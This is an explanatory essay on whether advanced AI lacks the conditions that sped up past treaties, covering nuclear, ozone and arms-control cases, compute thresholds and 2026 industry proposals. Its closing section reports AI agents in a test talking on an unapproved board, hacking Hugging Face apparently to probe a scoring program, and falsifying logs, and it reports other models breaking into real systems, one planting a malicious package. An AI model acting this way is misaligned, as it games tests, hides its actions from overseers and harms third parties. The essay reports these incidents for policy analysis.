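# Does advanced AI lack the conditions that made some treaties fast?

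## What counts as a fast treaty, and what did the fast ones share?

International agreements that restrict a technology usually take many years to negotiate, and many attempts fail. A few went much faster. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty banning most nuclear testing after ten days of talks in Moscow. In 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded.

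People who want governments to agree on limits or safeguards for advanced AI cite the fast treaties as evidence that diplomacy can keep up. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, up to systems that far exceed human ability. Sceptics answer that those treaties had help: a substitute for the banned thing, a public disaster that had just frightened people, armies that did not much care, a ban that negotiators could keep small, or great powers that were already in favour. They say AI has none of these advantages. Whether they are right depends first on which treaties were fast, and that depends on the date from which one starts counting.

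### Ten days or eight years

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, the American and British envoys met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 15 July. The delegations initialled the text on 25 July, their governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

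The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* page gives the length of the Moscow round as "only 12 days", slightly longer than the State Department's dates allow, and that of the whole effort as "more than eight years". The longer count starts in May 1955, when a five-country subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission first took up the subject, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* page. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford's (2003) collection of declassified American documents, dates the start of formal three-power talks in Geneva to 31 October 1958. Counted from then, the negotiation took a little under five years.

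All three counts are correct, but they measure different things. Governments took roughly eight years to go from first discussing the danger together to binding themselves. They needed only ten days once their leaders wanted a treaty and knew its approximate shape. Negotiators at Geneva had sought a ban on every kind of test and got stuck on inspections. The Moscow talks produced a narrower ban, which the United States had already proposed in 1959, 1961 and 1962, as Burr and Montford point out.

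A fast treaty is an agreement adopted within about two years of the start of the negotiation that produced its text. Adoption is when negotiators fix the final wording. States sign and ratify afterwards, and the agreement binds them only when it enters into force. By this definition, the test ban took ten days, because the Moscow talks produced its text. The definition favors optimists about a fast AI treaty, since it leaves out the years of failed or preparatory work beforehand. Using the ten days as a forecast for AI assumes that the equivalent of those years has already happened.

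### The cases

The eight agreements that people most often cite as fast all meet the two-year test. The last two rows of the table are borderline.

| Agreement | Negotiation of the text began | Text adopted | Time taken | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 15 July 1963 | 25 July 1963 (signed 5 August) | 10 days | 10 October 1963 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 12 July 1966 | 19 December 1966 | 5 months | 10 October 1967 |
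| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 2 months | 27 October 1986 |
| Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 2 months | 26 February 1987 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 9 months | 1 January 1989 |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | early 1994 | 13 October 1995 | about 19 months | 30 July 1998 |
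| Mine Ban Convention (anti-personnel mines) | October 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 11 months | 1 March 1999 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | 30 May 2008 | 15 months | 1 August 2010 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | 16 December 1971 | 29 months | 26 March 1975 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981, again March 1985 | 8 December 1987 | 6 years, or 33 months | 1 June 1988 |

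Like the test ban, the Outer Space Treaty, which keeps weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and bars national claims to the Moon, followed a long period of preparation. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) traces its drafting through a 28-nation UN subcommittee that met for about four weeks in all, in Geneva and then New York. The treaty's first three articles largely repeated a declaration that the General Assembly had passed unanimously in December 1963, and delegates spent a few minutes on the article against national claims. Governments took up the remaining points in private talks. On 30 November 1966, negotiators were still working on four legal problems, including the definition of outer space, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty. President Johnson announced agreement on 8 December. Dembling and Arons also cite the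 Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a model for both the American and the Soviet drafts.

The Chernobyl conventions were negotiated even faster, given how many countries took part. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, ordered the drafts on 21 May 1986. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by consensus on 15 August, as the board reported in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Here too, earlier texts already existed. Watanabe's overview of the agency's treaty work, *Multilateral conventions*, lists model assistance agreements that the agency circulated in 1967 and guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on mutual help and on reporting accidents.

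Drafts lying ready are not among the five features that people usually name, though on this evidence they may deserve a place.

The last column matters too, because an agreement can be quick to write and slow to bind anyone. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years after adoption to enter into force, and the cluster munitions convention took more than two. Much of the difference comes from the rules for entry into force. The early notification convention needed the consent of only three states and then thirty days, so it took effect a month after adoption. The test ban needed ratification by its three original parties, and the Mine Ban Convention needed forty ratifications. For a technology that changes from year to year, a government would want to know how long a treaty takes to enter into force as much as how long it takes to draft.

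The Biological Weapons Convention is a borderline case because its starting date is debatable. Britain proposed a draft in July 1969, but until March 1971 the Soviet Union insisted that the same treaty also cover chemical weapons. The convention took 29 months from the British draft, which narrowly misses the cutoff for a fast treaty, but under nine months from the Soviet change of position.

The INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, has the same problem to a greater degree. Talks opened in November 1981, the Soviet delegation walked out two years later, and a new round began in March 1985. Even counting from the later date, the treaty took 33 months. Both agreements are still worth considering because, unlike the ban on blinding lasers, they dealt with weapons that at least one superpower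 had built in quantity.

### Five conditions that might save time

An enabling condition is a feature of the problem or its politics that is said to make quick agreement more likely. Five are commonly cited.

- A substitute is something that gives most of the benefit of the restricted thing without the danger. It could save time because the parties have less to lose, and so less to haggle over in the way of exemptions and compensation.
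- A shock is a sudden, public event that changes what governments think is at stake. It could save time by moving a subject from technical committees to the desks of ministers, who can set deadlines; the IAEA's board ordered its two drafts less than four weeks after Chernobyl.
- Low military value means that armed forces expect to give up little that they need. It could save time because defence ministries, which in many capitals can hold up a treaty for years, have no reason to.
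- Narrow scope means that negotiators can draw a line around one part of a problem and leave the disputed remainder outside. It could save time by taking the hardest question off the table, as the Moscow negotiators did when they left out underground tests.
- Support of the major powers means that the states with most of the restricted thing want an agreement. It could save time because they can settle the core between themselves and bring the others a nearly finished text. For the Outer Space Treaty the Americans and the Soviets submitted drafts on the same day, 16 June 1966, and Dembling and Arons found few differences of substance between them.

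Few of the cases had all five. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the mine and the cluster munitions conventions. The test ban limited testing of the most important weapons of its age, and in April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were still arguing for "an energetic test program in all environments" (quoted in Burr and Montford). The five conditions are therefore better understood as things that helped in some cases than as requirements for a fast treaty. The list was also drawn from successes, which leaves open whether the conditions cause speed at all.

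### Three kinds of AI agreement

"An AI treaty" could mean very different things, and the conditions bear on them differently.

The lightest version is a notification agreement, under which states warn each other of serious incidents. The obvious template is the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. An AI counterpart might require a government to warn others as soon as it learns that an AI system on its territory has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into computers abroad.

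A human-control agreement would require people to make certain military decisions, or ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement had no legal force, but a treaty with the same content would count as a human-control agreement.

The most demanding kind is a development limit, which caps, slows or halts the building of more capable systems. The fullest worked example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban large training runs, gather AI chips into monitored facilities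 and set up an international agency to inspect them. Its drafters say that they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

A notification agreement would not require anyone to give anything up, so governments would not need a substitute for the AI systems they report on. High military value would also be a smaller obstacle, although states might still hide incidents that embarrass them or reveal secret programmes. The prospects for a human-control agreement depend almost entirely on military value. A development limit would need all five conditions in its favour, because it would take away something that firms and armed forces badly want.

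Some of the usual comparisons are therefore poor. The Chernobyl conventions did not close any reactors, so their speed is weak evidence that governments could cap AI development quickly. The lack of a substitute for advanced AI is also no argument against a quick agreement to report accidents.

### Verification and training compute

Two technical ideas come up whenever people discuss the more demanding kinds of agreement.

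Verification is how one state checks that another keeps its promise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how it works for nuclear weapons. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors measure the stocks and watch the sites. To find secret facilities, the inspectors rely largely on tips from national intelligence services. Washington and Moscow tracked each other's missiles by satellite and, under some treaties, also sent inspectors. For nuclear tests, a network of 300 stations detects the sound waves and airborne particles from explosions.

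Baker reports that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failure, though they faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, which is a problem for anyone who wants a strict, well-policed AI treaty soon.

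Baker focuses on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips, because data centres of that size are easier to find and inspect than software. He concludes that checking these data centres could become about as manageable as checking nuclear facilities, but only if somebody first develops affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the secrets on them, which is a demanding condition. He adds that states were likely to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because in 2023 they considered AI less dangerous.

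Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, which involves repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A compute threshold limits how many of these operations anyone may use to train a model.

The If Anyone Builds It draft sets several thresholds for the computation used in training. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report the run in advance and could be refused permission. Above 10²⁴, the run would be illegal. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³.

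The draft measures computing power against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second. At full rated speed, one H100 would take about 32 years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen would take two years. The draft requires any cluster of more than sixteen chips to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed and would take longer, so a developer who wanted to break the limit in a few months would need many more chips than the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The limit is also strict by industry standards. Outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around twenty times higher.

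Treaty drafters are drawn to compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but compute is an imperfect proxy for the capability of the finished system, which is what the drafters care about. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an agreement among the NATO countries and China that would cap training compute, and notes that even a cap below current practice would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. To address this, the If Anyone Builds It draft would also restrict some kinds of research and let its agency change the thresholds over time.

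## Is there anything to use in place of the AI that would be banned?

A cap on training compute would stop developers from building their next, larger models, and people would have to use something else instead. They would fight the cap less if the substitute were good. A good substitute also leaves states with less to negotiate over, and it can turn producers from opponents into supporters. A company that expects to sell the replacement gains from a rule that removes the old product from the market, especially if the rule also binds its foreign competitors.

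The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer. In the popular account, agreement was easy because chemical companies already had replacements. If that were right, a quick limit on AI development would need a substitute to exist before talks began.

### What could replace CFCs in 1987

Manufacturers used CFCs to propel sprays, cool refrigerators and cars, blow foam and clean circuit boards. Spray cans had old, simple alternatives in butane, propane and hand pumps. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, American consumers bought far fewer sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most of those that contained CFCs. With most of the spray market gone, the industry had less CFC business to defend. Many air conditioners in buildings already ran on HCFC-22,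 a related gas that does much less harm because most of it breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, car air conditioners and electronics. Chemists knew of a promising coolant, HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and so does not attack ozone. But nobody was making it on a commercial scale in 1987, and manufacturers had not finished testing it for toxicity. The telephone company AT&T announced a citrus-based solvent for cleaning circuit boards in January 1988, four months after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol.

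To measure how much of this work came after the treaty, the economist Eugenie Dugoua counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned molecules that could replace CFCs. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2025), she compared these counts with those for molecules that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. The counts for the substitutes rose far more once governments had signed. If general progress in chemistry had produced the substitutes, the counts for both groups should have moved together. Her 2021 working paper put the increase at about 400 per cent for patents and 500 per cent for articles. A summary of her research attributes almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes to the period after Montreal.

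Dugoua's counts of patents and articles are strong evidence against the claim that replacements were ready to use. But patents and articles measure effort, and a company can know that a molecule would work long before it patents a way of making it, so chemists may still have had a good idea in 1987 of where to look.

Governments could sign anyway because the first version of the protocol required fairly little. Industrial countries had to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, and those that still allowed CFC sprays could make a good part of that cut by giving them up. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the targets were meant to force the development of technology that did not yet exist. As the replacements arrived, governments tightened the targets in 1990 and again in 1992. By 1996 the United States and the European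 Union had ended CFC production and imports, with minor exemptions, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*.

This evidence suggests that the treaty led to the development of most of the substitutes. In 1987 the negotiators had easy replacements for some uses and could reasonably expect replacements for the rest. That is a weaker condition than requiring substitutes to exist already, and AI has a better chance of meeting it.

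### Why DuPont changed its mind

The expectation came largely from DuPont, the American chemical company that sold CFCs as Freon and made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had looked for replacements in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further American regulation began to seem less likely. In September 1986 an industry alliance that included DuPont came out in favour of international limits, and then DuPont did too. The company indicated that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation created the demand.

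DuPont still opposed deep cuts. In early March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify them. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days the company promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

There are two common explanations for the first change, in 1986. One is profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while the replacements would sell for several times the price and favour companies with large research departments. The other is regulation, to which Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight. Companies had learned little about substitutes since 1980, but they expected the American government to act on its own, and a treaty would at least bind their European and Japanese competitors. The two explanations are compatible. DuPont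 also had little to lose if it was wrong, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

### The price of Montreal and the price of Kyoto

American officials could also see that the treaty was cheap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this central to his comparison with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases and which the United States never ratified. His *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs without other countries doing the same, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, he uses an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits.

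Benefits that run to 2165 depend heavily on how one values a life saved in the distant future, so the exact ratio for Montreal is not very reliable. But the gap is so wide that it would remain even after a large correction. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had played down the more basic difference that a much broader set of human activities causes climate change, so governments need a much wider range of measures to deal with it.

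Advanced AI resembles CFCs in some ways and fossil fuels in others. Like CFCs, it comes from a small number of companies, which makes it easier to find the people who would have to change. But its uses are as varied as those of fossil fuels, and no government has an accepted estimate of what a limit would cost or prevent. For CFCs, the EPA could multiply a predicted loss of ozone by a known effect of ultraviolet light on skin. A limit on AI is worth having if the cut in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the damage the disaster would do, exceeds the value of the benefits that people forgo. Informed people disagree about that probability by orders of magnitude, and about how much a given limit would change it.

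A substitute would make that disagreement matter less. If it provided most of the same benefits, even a small reduction in risk would justify the limit.

### What people could use instead

The simplest candidate is the AI that already exists. Under a development limit, people could keep using the models they have, and companies could keep finding new uses for them. These models are already capable. In October 2026, according to Business Standard, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, some of them better than published designs by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in its 2025 *AI progress and recommendations* that AI at about the level of that time should spread everywhere with little extra regulation, and treated superintelligence as a separate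 matter.

If a ban froze development, existing models would be an unusually good substitute for present users. Someone whose CFC refrigerator broke in 1995 needed a new kind of refrigerator, whereas today's AI users would keep the models they have. They would lose whatever later models could have done. A freeze would also leave existing dangers in place, including those from agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), some of which broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

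A second candidate is narrow AI systems, which each do one kind of task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Some people who want governments to ban general-purpose AI smarter than humans would develop powerful narrow tools instead. These could keep much of the medical benefit, because many problems in biology are prediction problems with plenty of data. But each tool needs its own data and its own team, and a protein model can't run a clinical trial, write software or identify when two fields have been working on the same problem.

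Narrow tools can also take a lot of computation to train. The protein model ESM3, released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations, which would put it just over the limit in the If Anyone Builds It draft. A treaty that relied on narrow systems as its substitute would need to exempt those above the limit.

The third candidate is "Scientist AI", a design meant to keep the generality of advanced AI but remove its agency. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who did much of the early work on modern AI, proposed it with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both include estimates of uncertainty in their outputs, and neither has goals or acts in the world. Researchers could ask the system which experiment to run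 next. Developers could also use it as a guard on an AI agent, by asking how likely the agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

People who use Scientist AI give up the ability to delegate work to it. Companies pay for AI that can work the way Claude Mythos 5 did when it improved its quantum circuits in a loop, with an automatic evaluator scoring each attempt and no person involved between rounds. The worry is that anybody could build such a loop around Scientist AI by feeding its answers into a program that carries them out. The 2025 paper was also a research plan, with no finished system. A version that matched the best general models would probably need comparable training compute, so a simple compute cap would ban both.

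### Generality and delay

None of the candidate substitutes offers what the developers say they are building. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to greatly speed up economic growth, as he writes in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On this view, the value comes from a single system that can do almost any intellectual work, and a limit on development would remove that breadth. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI's leaders at the time, thought the benefits so large and the technology so hard to contain that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime (*Governance of superintelligence*, 2023).

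One reply is that a limit only postpones the benefits. If a system that would have arrived in 2030 arrives in 2035, people lose five years of its use but still have it after that. Amodei argued for a slower pace in the same September essay and assured readers that progress "will still seem fast".

The reply is sound but incomplete, because a five-year delay can do a lot of harm. Amodei mentions in that essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The reply also assumes that somebody eventually lifts the limit. A cap that ends when developers can show certain safeguards is a delay, but one with no stated way out may be permanent, and governments would be right to treat the two differently when they weigh the harm.

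A deeper difficulty is that AI's danger may not be separable from its usefulness, as it was with CFCs. The chlorine in CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but the cooling depended on other properties, such as boiling point, so chemists could remove the chlorine and keep the cooling. (Some of the substitutes, the HFCs, are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down.) Scientist AI is a bet that developers can likewise remove agency from AI and keep it useful. That may work if the danger comes from agency. But if it comes from capability itself, a system as capable as the banned one would be about as dangerous, and no full substitute is possible even in principle.

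OpenAI's leadership has recently leaned towards the second view. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warn that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that wants what its makers intended) "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

### What the companies asked for on 30 November 2026

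That essay appeared within hours of one by Amodei, and together they are the nearest thing AI has to DuPont's announcement of 1986.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give independent evaluators almost as much access as employees have. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, the proposed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next.

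The last element, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, is closest to a development limit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he weighed two versions of it. One would limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. The other, which he prefers, would forbid companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

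He paired this with steps by Anthropic itself. The company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller internal research continued. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research on more capable successors. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times.

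Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. They wanted common rules for competitive reasons. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards. The essay does not explain who would enforce the limits. It says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, whereas in 2023 both men had thought that trying to stop superintelligence was the risky course.

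Much of this resembles DuPont in 1986. Leading producers want rules that bind everyone, because restraint puts them at less of a disadvantage when rivals must show it too. They also have reason to expect regulation whatever they say. According to The Business Times, the Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. As with DuPont, critics suspect a commercial motive. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

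Support can be useful even when its motive is selfish. DuPont was a more reliable ally of the treaty because it wanted to sell replacements. The more serious doubt is whether the companies will back a binding text. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had so far promoted a single federal bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reports him as saying that the bill would have overridden certain state laws and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. UA.News adds that one of the company's lobbyists later promised to revise it. Bullock proposed writing the law that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

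DuPont is a poor comparison for AI developers because it had other products to sell. It could leave the CFC business and stay in the coolant business, and 98 per cent of its revenue came from products other than CFCs. An AI developer under a strict development limit would have only its existing models to sell, and competitors could match those before long. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News, and its investors were presumably paying for models that do not exist yet.

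Safety is the closest thing these companies have to a replacement product. A developer with better safeguards than its rivals would gain from a law that required them, much as DuPont stood to gain from its laboratories. This gives the companies a reason to support conditions on development but not an end to it, which matches what they have proposed. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His company had sounded more open to a pause in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported the company's statement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development.

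In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei does not say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, and would like him to. If Amodei thinks it would be, his main obstacle is the lack of a treaty. If not, the obstacle is the value he places on the AI itself, and only a substitute for it would help.

DuPont's history is a reason not to treat the present refusal as final. In 1986 DuPont also accepted limits and rejected a phase-out. It announced a phase-out eighteen months later, but by then it had another business to move into.

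### What the lack of a substitute rules out

A notification agreement needs no substitute. Under a human-control agreement, AI can still advise while a person decides, which is a fairly good substitute. For nuclear weapons, this keeps nearly all the benefit, since a commander can still use AI to interpret warnings. For weapons that pick their own targets, the substitute is a remotely operated weapon, which stops working when an enemy jams the radio link.

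There are only partial substitutes for the AI that a development limit would ban. Current users would lose almost nothing if they kept existing models, and narrow systems could provide some of the scientific benefit, but neither would replace the general systems that companies and governments expect. A full and permanent ban therefore lacks the Montreal Protocol's advantage of having good substitutes. A limit that begins modestly and exempts narrow tools is in a better position because it would give companies a reason to invest in safer designs, as the first CFC targets did. However, it is much less certain that a safe design of equal power exists for AI than it was for refrigerators.

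## Has AI had the kind of shock that set off earlier treaties?

A good substitute makes an agreement easier to accept, but it doesn't give governments a reason to sign now rather than in five years. In the usual account, a shock gives them that reason. Governments neglect a danger until a reactor explodes or a war nearly starts, and then they agree on something within months.

AI seems to have followed this pattern in 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems by what turned out to be AI agents run by OpenAI. On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. That was 71 days later, less than half the time between the Chernobyl accident and the two conventions that followed it. But American officials were already discussing such a channel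 in May, so the timing is weaker evidence that the attack prompted the agreement than it first appears.

### Two shocks that worked

Most shocks do not lead to treaties. Comparing those that did with those that didn't suggests four requirements. The shock has to be public, so that leaders can't deal with it quietly. Governments have to agree on its cause closely enough to choose a remedy. It has to threaten the main parties alike, because otherwise one of them will see an advantage it can exploit. And it has to point to a remedy that negotiators can write down. These requirements are based on a handful of cases, so they are only a rough guide.

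The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 met all four. At its height, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev, and he broadcast his last offers on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow. Both sides had come close to a nuclear war that neither wanted, and both could see that they needed a faster line. On 20 June 1963, just under eight months after the crisis ended, they signed a memorandum setting up the Moscow-Washington hotline, a teleprinter link that began working on 30 August.

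Strategists and journalists had promoted a direct line for several years before the crisis made the idea urgent. In April 1962, the United States had also included faster communication between governments in a disarmament proposal.

Chernobyl led to treaties in much the same way. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Neighbouring countries were angry that nobody had warned them, so the remedy was to require such warnings. The two conventions followed five months later.

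Governments adopted the two treaties without agreement on why the Chernobyl reactor had exploded. Experts finished drafting both texts ten days before Soviet scientists began presenting their first full explanation at a meeting in Vienna. That explanation mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 an IAEA advisory group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The notification treaty didn't depend on the cause, because its drafters only had to agree that radiation had crossed borders and that the warning had come late.

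The size of the accident probably mattered too. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The world's press covered the accident, but it released little radiation and none that affected another country. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines followed, but no convention did.

### What the ozone hole did

The ozone hole is the most cited shock in environmental diplomacy, but it fits the pattern least well. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third, a larger loss than anyone had predicted.

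Scientists disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole throughout the nine months of the Montreal negotiations. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought that changing winds were bringing up air with little ozone, or that a peak in solar activity had created nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. To settle the matter, NASA and other agencies flew instruments into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987. They found that ozone dropped where a reactive form of chlorine rose, which was close to proof that chlorine was the cause. The scientists announced this at the end of September, two weeks after governments adopted the protocol.

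Benedick, the American negotiator, maintained that delegates had set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it, and had relied on computer models of slower, worldwide ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed, arguing in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made delegates more willing to act on uncertain science even though they kept it out of the formal discussion. Both could be right, since the hole could have worried delegates without entering their arguments. Litfin's claim is harder to test, however, because it concerns what delegates had in mind rather than what they discussed.

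The effect of the ozone hole is much easier to see after 1987. Alarm about the hole may have helped governments agree to a modest first limit while its cause was still uncertain, but DuPont's promise to give up CFCs and the stricter targets of 1990 came only after scientists had established the cause.

### Shocks that started races

The bombing of Hiroshima was an enormous, public shock with a clear cause. It led to a serious proposal, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity and carry out inspections freely, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

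The Soviet Union replied within days that the bombs should be eliminated first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the Americans still had a monopoly, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already set up a crash bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

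The third requirement was not met after Hiroshima. The bombing frightened Soviet leaders because the United States had the bomb, and the quickest way to address that fear was to build their own.

Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of October 1957, had the same effect in the other direction. Americans saw that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also deliver a warhead, and Congress paid for more missiles, a new space agency and better science teaching. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva the following year to discuss protection against surprise attack but reached no agreement. The Outer Space Treaty came nine years after Sputnik, when both countries had satellites.

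Sputnik and Hiroshima each demonstrated a capability that one side had and the other lacked, which gave the other side a reason to catch up. Chernobyl created no such incentive because it demonstrated a failure. The AI events of 2026 include both demonstrations of capability and failures.

### The incidents of 2026

In the spring, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people in government and industry regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

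The attack on Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The American broadcaster VOA, relying on Reuters, reported that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

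According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, had put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Google and Meta also reported agents that had hacked other companies during safety tests, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the September talks. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, part of its Medicare system. VOA's account of that breach describes no harm beyond the unauthorised access.

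These incidents were closer in harm to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl. As far as is publicly known, nobody was injured in any of them. The victims had to investigate and repair their systems, and some temporarily lost control of private data or code.

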